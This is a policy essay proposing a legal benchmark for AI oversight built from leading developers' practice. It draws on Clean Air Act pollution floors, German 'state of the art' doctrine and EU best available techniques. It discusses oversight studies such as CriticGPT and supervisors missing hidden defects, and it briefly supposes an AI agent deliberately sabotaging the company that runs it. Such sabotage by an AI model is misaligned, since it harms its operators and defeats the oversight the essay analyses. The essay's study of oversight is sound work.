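# Setting a legal benchmark for AI oversight from the practices of leading developers

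## What a best-available benchmark is and the argument for it

A best-available benchmark is a legal standard set by the best existing practice rather than by a number or method that legislators specify. Pollution law has used the idea for decades. Under the Clean Air Act, American regulators calculate minimum limits on hazardous air pollutants from what the best-performing plants achieve. European law uses a looser version in clauses that require the "state of the art", and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now contains several such clauses. For AI oversight, a best-available benchmark would require every developer of advanced models to check and correct those models at least as well as the best developers already do.

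### Oversight methods and the companies that use them

An oversight method is a procedure people use, often with help from other AI systems, to check what an AI model does and correct it. In the simplest method, a person reads a model's answer and rates it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, uses such ratings to steer what the model learns to do.

Reading an AI's output works as oversight only while the reader can tell good work from bad. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were not visible. The supervisors were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. They ran generic checks or misread evidence of the defects.

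Scalable oversight methods are meant to keep working when a model's work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one built at OpenAI, a model called CriticGPT that looks for mistakes in code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that the location of the bugs would be known. The contractors then ranked competing critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT was trained on the rankings. Human reviewers who used CriticGPT started with its list of criticisms, removed the bad ones and occasionally added more. They wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers who worked without it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code.

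The critic also turned up mistakes that a first check had let through. Where it objected to an answer that one contractor had rated flawless, contractors who read the objection agreed in 24 percent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without the critic, a second contractor marked down a "flawless" answer that far only 6 percent of the time. (The critic had chosen which answers to reopen, so the gap between those figures mixes better checking with better aim.)

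How much the human added is less clear. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CriticGPT improved individual reviewers, but that human-machine teams did no better than CriticGPT alone. The original results show the same for the number of real problems found. The human reviewers helped by rejecting false alarms, since CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. The design of the AI assistance also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied too heavily on an AI fact-checking assistant when it displayed its own explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Two developers could therefore both report that "humans review outputs with AI assistance" even if the quality of their reviews differed greatly.

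In late 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts those three among the leaders. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight companies, adding Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The group is small on any list, and use is even more concentrated. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments.

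### Three ways to write a safety duty

A fixed rule sets a limit or names a method. It might require a person to review one in twenty of an agent's actions, or require a critic model to read all AI-written code. Such a rule is clear, and an inspector can enforce it, but it becomes outdated. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues against writing today's technical safety standards into statute because criteria suited to current models will soon have the wrong numbers or not apply at all. Legislators can instead let an agency set the number. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one pending American bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal AI standards body require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Delegation makes the rule easier to revise, but the agency still has to know which level to specify.

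A risk-based duty starts from the harm that society will tolerate and works back to the precautions. Under American law on common air pollutants, for example, the federal regulator sets air quality standards to protect health and welfare, and the states then plan the controls that will meet them. AI companies' safety policies take a similar approach. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes them as voluntary commitments to keep risk within acceptable levels. It also discusses the "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the chance of catastrophe from a given system in a given setting is below an acceptable threshold. A risk-based duty would be preferable if anyone could measure the risk, but Pistillo concedes that safety cases for AI were still best guesses and that no one could reliably quantify how much confidence they deserve.

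A practice-based duty is defined by what others already do. *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards* (Morag-Levine, 2024) shows how this differs from reasoning from harm, using the example of ethanol plants. The plants emit compounds that contribute to smog, and scrubbers can remove much of them. A uniform technology standard requires every plant to install scrubbers, while a standard based on local air quality does not require them in relatively unpolluted areas. The uniform standard applies without proof of harm, which is its main attraction for AI. A regulator who cannot say how dangerous a model is may still be able to say that its developer oversees it less well than a competitor does. The regulator can also answer the complaint that the standard is impossible to meet by pointing to a developer that already meets it.

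Lawmakers have so far written mostly weak versions of this benchmark for AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate standards and best practices, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*. The federal FRONTIER Act, in the version summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), would go further and require developers' safety frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches and best practices. But a widely accepted practice can fall well short of the best one. If only one laboratory uses a better method of catching a misbehaving agent, that method is not widely accepted, but a best-available benchmark would start with it.

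### Four decisions behind any benchmark

To turn "do as well as the best" into a usable rule, somebody has to decide whose practice counts, what to measure, which statistic of the results becomes the standard, and when to recalculate it.

Suppose a regulator plants known faults in the work of each developer's AI agents, much as OpenAI's contractors planted bugs, and records the share that the developer's oversight catches. Five developers score 92, 88, 81, 70 and 55 percent. Three weaker firms, which the regulator may or may not include, score 50, 45 and 40 percent.

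| Statistic that becomes the standard | Pool of five | Pool of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 92 | 92 |
| Average of the top three | 87 | 87 |
| Median | 81 | 62.5 |
| Average of all | 77.2 | 65.1 |

The pool is the set of firms whose performance goes into the computation. Adding three weak firms lowers the median by more than 18 points, though no firm's oversight has become worse. A standard based on a fixed number of top performers doesn't change when weak firms are added, but in an industry this small, it lets one or two companies in effect write the rule. A regulator could draw the pool from the firms that the law covers, though the two groups need not be the same. ARI's blueprint, for example, would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

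Choosing what to measure is harder. A regulator could measure results, such as the share of planted faults caught, or effort. ARI favors having developers report auditable figures on effort, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined. Effort is easier to count, but the confident supervisors in *Looks Fine to Me* would have scored well on it. A sensible measure of results has to include false alarms, because a method that flags everything catches every fault and is useless. The regulator would then have to compare methods on both faults caught and false alarms.

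When the benchmark is recomputed matters because the models change so fast. Pistillo notes that an international technical standard usually takes about three years to develop. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If that trend held, it would double nine times in three years, an increase of about five-hundredfold. But recomputing the benchmark every few months would give developers a new target before they had met the old one.

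European law already refers to the state of the art. But in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) observe that neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice specifies how to determine which measures qualify, how to judge between competing claims, or when to update what regulators expect. They propose answering these questions through a process of expert assessment.

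### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to calculate a minimum standard for AI oversight from the measured performance of the best developers. The idea is an extrapolation from other fields, especially air pollution law.

Some proposals come close to a best-available benchmark. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) suggested that agencies set standards identifying the best practices that emerge from industry commitments. The group's 2026 blueprint calls for "an adaptable and rising floor", which the government could raise when a developer demonstrates stronger measures. But the blueprint would have the regulator set standards by independent judgment, not by "averaging industry custom" or adopting the industry's best practices as a matter of course.

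ARI reasonably worries that companies would end up writing their own rules, because an average of what companies do is still something they chose. But a formula obliges the regulator to act when practice improves, whereas an agency with full discretion can be slow or give way to lobbying. Whether that is worth the loss of flexibility depends on how well the formula's inputs measure oversight.

The word "floor" in the current American debate can mislead here. When the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline, Representative Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could add stronger protections to the federal ones (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). As Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, the government would set the safety standards itself.

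### The argument in five premises

With no proposal to quote, the argument has to be assembled. It runs as follows.

1. The regulator can see what the leading developers do.
2. Someone can rank oversight methods from better to worse.
3. What one developer does, the others can adopt.
4. The leaders will keep improving while the rule is in force.
5. The best existing practice is good enough to be worth requiring.

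If all five hold, a law can hold every covered developer to the best practice, and the standard will rise without new legislation.

Visibility comes first because a regulator cannot compute a benchmark from practices it cannot observe. An inspector can put an instrument in a smokestack, but much AI oversight happens inside companies, on models they have not released. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, which ARI (2026) published, a coalition of advocacy groups said that lawmakers have no meaningful insight into whether companies follow best practices or even their own commitments. The groups were campaigning for mandatory audits, so they had reason to put it strongly. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2025) of the Future of Life Institute, which also signed the letter, reported a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices. If the reviewers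 are right, a benchmark computed from published frameworks would reflect companies' written policies rather than their practices.

The ranking premise can fail even with perfect access. When CriticGPT made more claims, it caught more bugs but also made more false claims. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance is best for training. If one developer's oversight catches more faults and another's raises fewer false alarms, neither is "the best" until somebody decides how to weigh false alarms against missed faults.

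The duty is fair to companies that lag only if they can adopt the leaders' methods. A plant owner can do this by buying a scrubber. But CriticGPT started from the same saved model as the ChatGPT it was compared with and was trained on rankings by OpenAI's contractors, so a rival would have to rebuild it around a different model and might get a different result. The rule might then require something that most of the industry could not do, however much it spent.

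The premise that leading developers will keep improving their oversight distinguishes a best-available benchmark from an ordinary fixed rule. If they stop improving it, the standard stops rising while models keep getting more capable. The rule itself may affect whether they stop. A developer that shows regulators a better method invites a stricter requirement next time, which is a reason to keep the method quiet. But it may choose to disclose the method if the stricter requirement would hurt competitors more.

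A duty based on leading developers' practices isn't tied to a level of acceptable risk, so it doesn't guarantee that their oversight is adequate. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute judged that companies' safety practices fell short of emerging standards, including the EU Code. The best practice may still be worth requiring, because bringing the weakest developers up to the level of the strongest could reduce risk even where the strongest fall short, as long as nobody treats compliance as proof of safety. ARI's blueprint would help with this by giving developers that meet the federal standard no immunity and no presumption against liability under state law.

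## How the Clean Air Act sets a minimum from the best-performing plants

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers hazardous air pollutants such as mercury, benzene and asbestos. Since 1990 it has specified whose performance the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must look at, which statistic the agency must compute and when it may consider cost. Legislators designing a benchmark for AI oversight would face the same choices, and they can see how EPA's benchmarks have fared in court.

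### Why Congress turned away from risk-based limits

Until 1990, EPA had to set limits on toxic pollutants that gave an "ample margin of safety to protect the public health", according to *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that reviews EPA's national standards. EPA therefore had to work out how much of a substance people could safely breathe before regulating it, and it seldom managed to. *National Lime Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) quotes a Senate committee's complaint that in 18 years the agency had regulated "only some sources of only seven chemicals".

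Congress responded by writing a long list of pollutants into the statute itself, with deadlines. EPA had two years to issue standards for at least 40 categories of plant and ten years to finish them all. It no longer had to establish a safe dose first. It had to find out what the cleanest plants in each industry were emitting and use that to set a minimum for the rest. (The Act kept a later review of any remaining health risk.)

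EPA may still use a health threshold where one "has been established", and its attempt to do so for brick and ceramics kilns suggests what Congress wanted to avoid. The kilns emit hydrogen chloride, hydrogen fluoride and chlorine, and EPA concluded that none of the three posed a cancer risk. Sentelle (2018) wrote for the court in *Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the agency had hardly any studies to rely on. The court also rejected EPA's safety margin, because the agency's own worst-case model included cases above the level it considered safe. For metals from the same kilns, EPA used the measured emissions of the best performers, and the court accepted most of those calculations. Anyone who had to prove a safe level of AI oversight would face the same problem EPA faced with the three gases.

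### From a category of plants to a floor

EPA first sorts plants into categories and subcategories, then divides each into new and existing plants, as the D.C. Circuit (2024) explained in a dispute over industrial boilers. A category is roughly an industry, such as cement making. The full standards, called maximum achievable control technology (MACT) standards, apply to "major sources", which the U.S. Code defines as sites that emit, or could emit, at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of any combination.

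For each pollutant, EPA then computes a floor. In a category with 30 or more existing plants, the floor is the average emission level achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of the plants for which EPA has data, leaving out certain plants that only recently reached very low emissions. In a category with fewer than 30, the floor is the average of the best five. A new plant must do at least as well as the best controlled similar plant.

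The term "floor" is confusing, as the D.C. Circuit (2018) acknowledged, because the floor caps emissions. It sets the minimum strictness of the rule, so EPA may set a tighter limit but never a looser one.

Suppose an industry has five plants, which emit 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units of mercury per ton of product. The average is 4, so that is the floor for existing plants. The plants emitting 5 and 6 have to improve, while those emitting 2 and 3 could get somewhat worse. Anyone who builds a sixth plant has to make sure it emits no more than 2.

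The best 12 percent of 500 brick kilns would be 60 kilns, but in an industry with only five plants, the "best five" are all of them, and the floor is the industry average. *Approach for Applying the Upper Prediction Limit to Limited Datasets*, by EPA staff members Parker and Shrager (2014), describes an even smaller group, a subcategory of only two furnaces, both of which went into the pool.

Frontier AI is closer to the furnaces than to the brick kilns. For the five developers in the earlier example, the best-five rule would set the minimum at their average, 77.2 percent of planted faults caught, and the rule for new plants would set it at the best score, 92 percent. If a law treated each new model as a new source, the stricter rule would soon cover most models in use, because developers replace them so often. Factories last much longer, and EPA can't apply the stricter rule sooner by relabeling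 old equipment as new. In 2022 it classified boilers built at any time after 2010 as new, and the court held that it had misread the definition, according to a law reporter's summary, ELR's *United States Sugar Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024).

EPA computes each pollutant's floor separately, so a plant may have to match one competitor on mercury and another on lead. The D.C. Circuit upheld this practice in 2016, according to the law firm Quarles. Copying it for AI would be risky, because a rule that took the best figure for faults caught from one developer and the best figure for false alarms from another might require a combination that nobody has achieved.

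The pool may also include plants that emit less than the major-source threshold. Some brick kilns are below it only because they have installed controls, and the brick industry argued that EPA should not count them when it computed a floor for major sources. Sentelle accepted EPA's answer that these kilns would be major sources without the controls. The industry's reading would have excluded kilns from the pool because they had cut their emissions.

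EPA can average only the plants it has data on, and its data are sometimes incomplete. In *National Association of Clean Water Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Sentelle, 2013), the court reviewed limits on sewage sludge incinerators, which EPA had set under a neighboring section of the Act with almost the same wording. Working to a court deadline, the agency surveyed nine municipalities and added results from state databases. For some pollutants, it still had data from fewer than 12 percent of incinerators, so it used a sample-size formula to show that it had enough. The formula called for at least 11 observations for one type of incinerator and 14 for the other, and EPA had 12 and 15. The judges reran the calculation for the first type with a somewhat stricter precision setting and got 14, which would have left EPA short. They sent the calculation back and told the agency to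 justify its settings. An AI regulator would probably start with less data than EPA had.

### When cost counts

EPA considers cost only after it has set the floor. The Act requires the greatest reduction in emissions that is "achievable", taking into account cost, energy use, and health and environmental effects other than those on air quality. If a limit stricter than the floor passes that test, it becomes the standard. EPA can't loosen the floor because of cost, as Ginsburg and Tatel told an association of lime producers that had complained about the expense of controlling metals.

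EPA has often set standards no stricter than the floor. For plants that burn hazardous waste, it set 49 floors and only five beyond-the-floor standards. It proposed a stricter mercury limit for some sewage sludge incinerators, then dropped it after estimating the cost at $80,000 to $100,000 per pound of mercury removed. Its reasons have sometimes been poorly supported. In the cement case, EPA said that kilns couldn't switch to natural gas because there was not enough of it. As evidence, it cited a handwritten note on a report, but its lawyer could not read the note in court.

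A floor forces worse-performing plants to match results that other plants already get. It doesn't require anyone to invent better pollution controls, although the D.C. Circuit has called this system "technology-forcing". An AI benchmark built only from a floor would have the same limitation.

### Bad days and short tests

A plant's emissions vary from day to day, and test results vary further because field crews and laboratories differ. EPA normally tests a plant in three runs, each of which is a snapshot. If it set the limit at exactly the average of the best performers, those plants would fail a good share of their own tests. EPA therefore adds an allowance and calls the result the upper prediction limit. It estimates a level that the average of a future three-run test at the best-performing plants will stay below, with 99 percent confidence. For data that follow a bell curve, the formula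 is:

mean + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the test results, n is the number of test runs in the data, and m is the number of runs that inspectors average to decide whether a plant complies, usually three. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when there are fewer test runs in the data. Parker and Shrager give t as 2.90 for nine runs, 3.75 for five and 6.96 for three.

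If each of the five plants in the example has had one test run, the mean is 4, s is 1.58 and the square root is 0.73. The limit is then 4 + 3.75 × 1.58 × 0.73, or about 8.3. The dirtiest plant emits only 6, so no plant in the example would have to cut its emissions, though in a larger industry plants outside the pool might still exceed 8.3. The limit for the two furnaces was also about twice their average emissions, a ratio that EPA said was within the range it sees with larger datasets.

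The allowance can be even larger for new plants, because EPA often has only three runs from the best plant. Suppose the plant averaging 2 had runs of 0.5, 2 and 3.5.

| Data behind the limit | Mean | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Five plants, one run each | 4 | 8.3 |
| Best plant, three runs | 2 | 10.5 |
| Best plant, nine runs with the same mean and spread | 2 | 4.9 |

When the limits are calculated from three test runs, the limit for new plants is looser than the limit for existing ones, even though the best plant never emitted more than 3.5. Using nine runs lowers the limit for new plants by more than half.

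This happened with sewage sludge incinerators. For one incinerator design, EPA's calculation gave new units looser limits than existing units on two pollutants, hydrogen chloride and sulfur dioxide. The best incinerator's sulfur dioxide results ranged from 0.31 to 2.26, while those of the existing group ranged from 0.31 to 40.32. The Sierra Club argued that a method with such results could not be predicting much. EPA replied that a smaller dataset may vary more and so produce a higher limit. It also replaced the two limits for new units with those for existing units, reasoning that new units could not have the looser standard. Sentelle called the outcome "apparently illogical" and sent the method back to EPA for a better explanation.

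EPA supplied one, and the court accepted the method in general in 2016 and for small datasets in 2018. Under Parker and Shrager's approach, the agency does not use the formula on fewer than three runs, and it re-examines any limit based on fewer than seven. It may check whether it chose the right plant as the best, or lower the confidence level to 95 or 90 percent. In the example, using 95 percent would cut the new-plant limit from 10.5 to about 5.6. EPA still has to give reasons for such adjustments. In 2018 Sentelle returned five brick-kiln floors that the agency had adjusted with only cursory explanations. For two of them, it had used the second-best kiln instead of the best.

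EPA's reply is statistically sound, since a regulator who knows little about a plant has to leave more room for error. But it means that a very good performer may barely tighten the standard until someone has measured it many times. AI oversight may have an advantage here, because planting several hundred faults in a model's work is probably easier than testing a smokestack several hundred times.

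### "Achieved" and "achievable"

EPA used to allow for variation more crudely. It identified the control technology used by the median plant among the best 12 percent, gathered data from every plant with that technology, and set the floor at the worst result. If the plants emitting 4 and 6 in the example both had fabric filters, the floor would be 6. The D.C. Circuit rejected this method in stages between 2000 and 2007.

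In *National Lime* the court upheld the method, mainly because Sierra Club had not argued in its opening brief that anything besides technology affected emissions. But the court rejected EPA's floors of "no control", meaning no limit at all, for hydrogen chloride, mercury and hydrocarbons, which no cement plant used technology to control. Judges Ginsburg and Tatel held that the Act requires a standard for every listed pollutant, whether or not anyone has a device to control it. Even if no plant has a device to catch mercury, some plants may emit less of it than others, and EPA can compute a floor from their emissions.

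Sierra Club made the missing argument the following year in *Cement Kiln*, a case about plants that burn hazardous waste. It said that the best plant might have a newer version of the equipment, better-trained operators or a better design. EPA's own documents supported the general point. Among plants with the same kind of dioxin control, measured levels ranged from 0.005 to 38.5 nanograms per cubic meter, a nearly 8,000-fold difference. EPA answered that every plant using the chosen technology had to be able to meet the floor.

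The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because Congress based the beyond-the-floor standard on what is "achievable" but the floor on what the best performers have actually "achieved." EPA therefore may not relax the floor so that every plant with the right equipment can pass. The court also noted that EPA had considered a floor based on the average and variability of the top 12 percent, but had set it aside because some plants with the technology could not have met it. This suggested to the court that the results of the technology's worst users were a poor estimate of the best performers' emissions under their worst conditions.

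The court was more lenient about data quality. Plants often ran their compliance tests under deliberately bad conditions, adding metals to the waste and detuning the pollution controls, so that their permits would give them room to operate later. Sierra Club said that normal emissions were less than half as high. The court still let EPA use the tests because nobody had shown that they would prevent the agency from identifying the best plants and predicting their emissions under bad conditions. A floor computed from such tests will still be looser than the plants' ordinary performance.

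EPA tried again with brick kilns, proposing a floor for large existing kilns based on the best devices in use. Manufacturers objected that many kilns could not be retrofitted with them. In the final rule, EPA left kilns with those devices out of its ranking and called this a reasonable interpretation of "best performing". In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit rejected that reading as a new form of EPA's earlier argument. The court said that EPA could not define the best performers as those that all the others could match, and that if the agency disagreed with the Act, "it should take its concerns to Congress".

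The brick case is evidence for using a formula. EPA softened its rule after hearing from industry, and because the Act specified exactly whose results counted, outsiders could prove it and a court could stop it. But the precision led to long delays. The Act's deadline for finishing all the standards was November 2000. EPA issued its first brick rule in 2003, and a court struck it down in 2007. EPA replaced it in 2015, after Sierra Club had sued to make it act, and a court sent parts of the replacement back in 2018. Brick kilns hardly changed in that time, but AI models would change a lot over 15 years.

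Developers can get very different results from the same method, so a standard that described a best practice by naming the method, or that accepted the worst result any developer got from it, would repeat EPA's mistake in these cases.

A regulator can measure results indirectly, within limits. In *National Lime*, EPA had limited dust from cement kilns as a stand-in for toxic metals, which made up about one percent of the dust by weight. The court accepted this because the metals are always present in the dust and the equipment that catches dust also catches them. But it warned that the stand-in might fail if kilns changed fuel, since a different fuel could reduce metals more than dust. A planted fault is likewise a stand-in for a real one, and it would fail as a measure if a developer's oversight caught planted faults more readily than its models' real mistakes.

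### Clean clay and other luck

Brick makers use local clay because moving it far is impractical, and some clay produces less pollution when fired. EPA wanted to ignore this difference, arguing that the Act was concerned with deliberate steps to reduce emissions, not with the "happenstance" of having clean clay nearby. The D.C. Circuit, following *National Lime*, held that low emissions count whatever their cause. A kiln with cleaner clay can therefore tighten the standard for kilns without it.

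In Sentelle's example, one incinerator receives sewage sludge containing 100 units of pollutants and emits 50, while another receives sludge containing 30 and emits 25. EPA ranks plants by how much they emit, so the second counts as the better performer, even though it removes only a sixth of its pollutants and the first removes half.

Ranking plants by their emissions is defensible because people breathe those emissions. Counting the faults that slip through would be a strange way to rank AI developers on oversight, because it would favor a company whose customers give its models easy work. The share of planted faults caught, which corresponds to the share of pollutants removed, comes closer to measuring the oversight itself. But it ignores how many faults a model makes, so a regulator might reasonably want both measures.

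An AI regulator that followed the Clean Air Act could not let each company choose which measure of "best" applied to it. EPA once let brick kilns choose among mercury limits expressed per ton of brick, per hour or as a concentration. Judge Sentelle agreed that the agency could use any reasonable measure of "best", but held that it could not let each kiln choose the most favorable of several.

EPA may count an emissions result even if the plant does not normally achieve it. When EPA asked for data on kilns that fire toilets and sinks, the manufacturer Kohler switched on a scrubber that it had taken out of service at a kiln in South Carolina. EPA then counted that kiln among the best performers. Kohler challenged the rule and lost. Under a similar approach to AI, a developer that ran an expensive oversight method once, to answer a regulator's request, might help set the standard by doing so.

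### Plants that cannot reach the floor

Judge Williams agreed with the 2007 brick ruling but wrote separately to point out a paradox. The Act assumes that a beyond-the-floor standard will be stricter than the floor, but EPA must ignore cost when it sets the floor and consider it when it goes beyond. The floor may therefore be stricter than any standard EPA could call achievable for a kiln that has only dirty clay or could install the necessary controls only at enormous expense. Sentelle later thought this criticism "especially pointed" for sewage sludge incinerators, because a public treatment works has to accept whatever sewage arrives.

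Williams's answer was to use subcategories, since the Act lets EPA distinguish between "classes, types, and sizes" of plant. He thought keeping "achieved" and "achievable" in a sensible relation was a legitimate reason to do so. In the five-plant example, suppose the plants emitting 5 and 6 have no access to clean clay. If EPA gives them their own subcategory, their floor is 5.5 instead of 4. The floor for the other three falls to 3, so the plant emitting 4, which exactly met the old floor, now has to improve.

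Williams said that subcategories must be reasonable, and that even good ones might leave some plants unable to comply. EPA has usually based them on equipment. For example, it separated brick kilns that run continuously from those that fire in batches, and it sorted sludge incinerators by furnace design. Once EPA creates a subcategory, it must consider every plant in it. The D.C. Circuit faulted EPA for failing to do this for industrial boilers and at first struck down the affected standards, according to Justia's *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016). The court's later order, *United States Sugar Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2016), left the limits for 18 subcategories in place while EPA corrected them.

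An existing plant has up to three years to comply, and a permit can add a year if the plant needs it to install controls. The President may exempt a plant for two years at a time if the technology needed to comply is not available and the exemption is in the interest of national security.

AI companies could plausibly claim subcategories of their own. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot monitor how people use it, while one that runs the model on its own servers can. Holding both to the same monitoring standard would be like holding every kiln to the emissions of those that happen to have the cleanest clay. But with so few leading AI firms, a subcategory might contain only one, and that firm's existing practices would set the floor.

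### When EPA may prescribe a procedure

Section 112(h) allows EPA to replace the numerical limit with a work-practice standard if it finds that a numerical limit is not feasible. A work-practice standard may prescribe a design, a piece of equipment or a way of operating. A numerical limit counts as infeasible if the plant cannot release the pollutant through a stack or similar channel (or the law forbids it to), or if technological and economic limits make measurement impracticable for that class of plants.

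For coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking, the Act combines work practices with numerical limits. It directs EPA to write rules, where appropriate, on cleaning the oven doors and on the compounds that seal them. It also includes limits that an inspector can check, such as a maximum of 8 percent leaking doors.

EPA may not choose a work practice merely because it has no data. For some ceramics kilns, it required clean-burning fuel instead of setting a numerical floor, saying it lacked the measurements to calculate anything more precise. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in 2007 because EPA had never found that measuring the emissions was impracticable. The kilns already burned clean fuel, so the rule would not have reduced emissions.

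A plant may use a different method from the prescribed procedure if it proves that the method reduces emissions at least as much. EPA must also set a numerical standard instead whenever that is feasible, even if it has already prescribed a procedure.

A law on AI oversight could borrow all of this. Some events that oversight is meant to prevent, such as an agent deliberately sabotaging the company that runs it, may be too rare to measure. In those cases a regulator might have to prescribe a procedure, perhaps a second review before an agent changes a live system. Where planted faults can test the oversight, the regulator would have to run the test, and could not use missing results as an excuse if it had never tried to collect them. A developer with an unusual method could keep it by proving that it worked at least as well as the prescribed one.

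## What "state of the art" means in law, from German courts to the EU AI Act

The Clean Air Act specifies which plants regulators must compare and which statistic they must compute, while European statutes usually require only that a factory or a computer network match the "state of the art". Agencies and courts then work out which methods qualify. If a law on AI oversight used the same phrase, legislators would not have to amend it each time practice improved. But someone would still have to decide how well proven and how accessible a method must be before every developer has to match it.

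### Three levels in German law

In 1972 German authorities issued a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a nearby farm sued to revoke it. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the builder took every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An administrative court thought parliament should have written more concrete criteria for such a dangerous reactor. The question went to the German Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). Lawyers still use the judgment because it distinguishes three levels at which a legislature can set a technical requirement.

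The least demanding level is the generally accepted rules of technology. An agency or court applying it only has to find out what most practicing technicians think. This is fairly easy, but the majority view lags behind new technology. A law can avoid the lag by referring to the state of the art, which does not depend on general recognition or practical confirmation. Judges then have a harder job because they can no longer rely on the majority view. The most demanding level is the state of science and technology, which the Atomic Energy Act used.

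In *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, Schmitz explains how much the levels differ. The standard of generally accepted rules comes from building law. A method meets it if it has proved itself in practice and most experts accept it, even if a better one exists. The standard of the state of science and technology includes the latest knowledge, whether or not anyone can yet apply it. A reactor builder who could not take a necessary precaution would therefore not get a permit, even if nobody else could take it either.

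A measure can move through all three levels, according to an account that Schmitz quotes from TeleTrusT, a German IT security association. It starts as scientific knowledge, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and joins the generally accepted rules as it spreads. Eventually it loses recognition and nobody may rely on it any more. A critic model that finds bugs in code could follow the same path, from a research paper to a product to something every developer uses, and finally to a tool that newer models can fool. Schmitz concedes that the line between state of the art and generally accepted rules is hard to draw, and that a court may have to enter into disputes among technicians.

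German law is also not quite consistent about whether a method must be proven in practice. The constitutional court said that a method could be state of the art without practical confirmation. But under the country's air pollution statute, in the translation Schmitz quotes, a method's development must indicate that it is suitable in practice, and methods that have already worked in operation get special weight. A successful track record is therefore strong evidence under that statute, though apparently not strictly required.

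The judges' defense of open wording applies to AI at least as well as to reactors. They thought rigid safety rules, if anyone could write them at all, would hold back both technical development and protection, and called them a "regression at the expense of safety". They also admitted that open wording shifts the difficulty to agencies and courts, which have to supply the content the legislature left out. But they held that parliament itself had to decide whether to permit nuclear power, and that it might have to revisit that decision if circumstances changed.

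### When a method counts as available

A duty to match the best methods is fair only if companies can get them. EU law on industrial emissions deals with this by basing plants' permits on "best available techniques", and the 2010 Industrial Emissions Directive defines each word of that term. "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. "Techniques" include both a plant's equipment and how the operator designs, maintains and runs the plant. A technique is "available" if it is developed enough for the industry to use under economically and technically viable conditions. It can come from another country, as long as it is "reasonably accessible to the operator".

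European regulators therefore consider cost when deciding which techniques are available, whereas under the Clean Air Act cost matters only for standards stricter than the floor. If the cleanest of five plants used a filter that would bankrupt the other four, an American regulator would still include that plant's emissions in the average that sets the floor, while a European regulator could conclude that the filter was not an available technique.

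The broad meaning of "techniques" would suit AI oversight because two developers might run the same critic model, one with trained reviewers who have an hour for each piece of code and the other with rushed contractors. The European definition already covers how people operate equipment, whereas the D.C. Circuit had to infer from emissions data that equipment alone does not explain performance.

It is less clear whether a method has to be available to everyone or to the particular company. Schmitz infers that availability is objective in EU data protection and network security law, because those laws treat cost as a separate consideration. The method must be on the market in general, and a company's own lack of money doesn't make it unavailable. She adds that a tool might fail the test if a single vendor sells it to competitors only on abusive terms. This is a bigger problem for AI than for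 most industries, because a developer that builds an oversight tool around its own model may not offer it to competitors at all.

Product liability law raises the same issue about knowledge. A 1985 European directive made manufacturers liable for defective products even if they had not been careless, unless they could prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under the British statute that implemented this defense, the test was what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued, arguing that this test let British manufacturers escape liability just by taking their industry's standard precautions.

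In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice agreed with the Commission that the directive's defense depends on the most advanced knowledge that exists, whether or not the manufacturer had it, rather than on an industry's practices and safety standards. However, knowledge counts against a manufacturer only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The Commission still lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the British statute more leniently than this, and it could not cite any British decisions.

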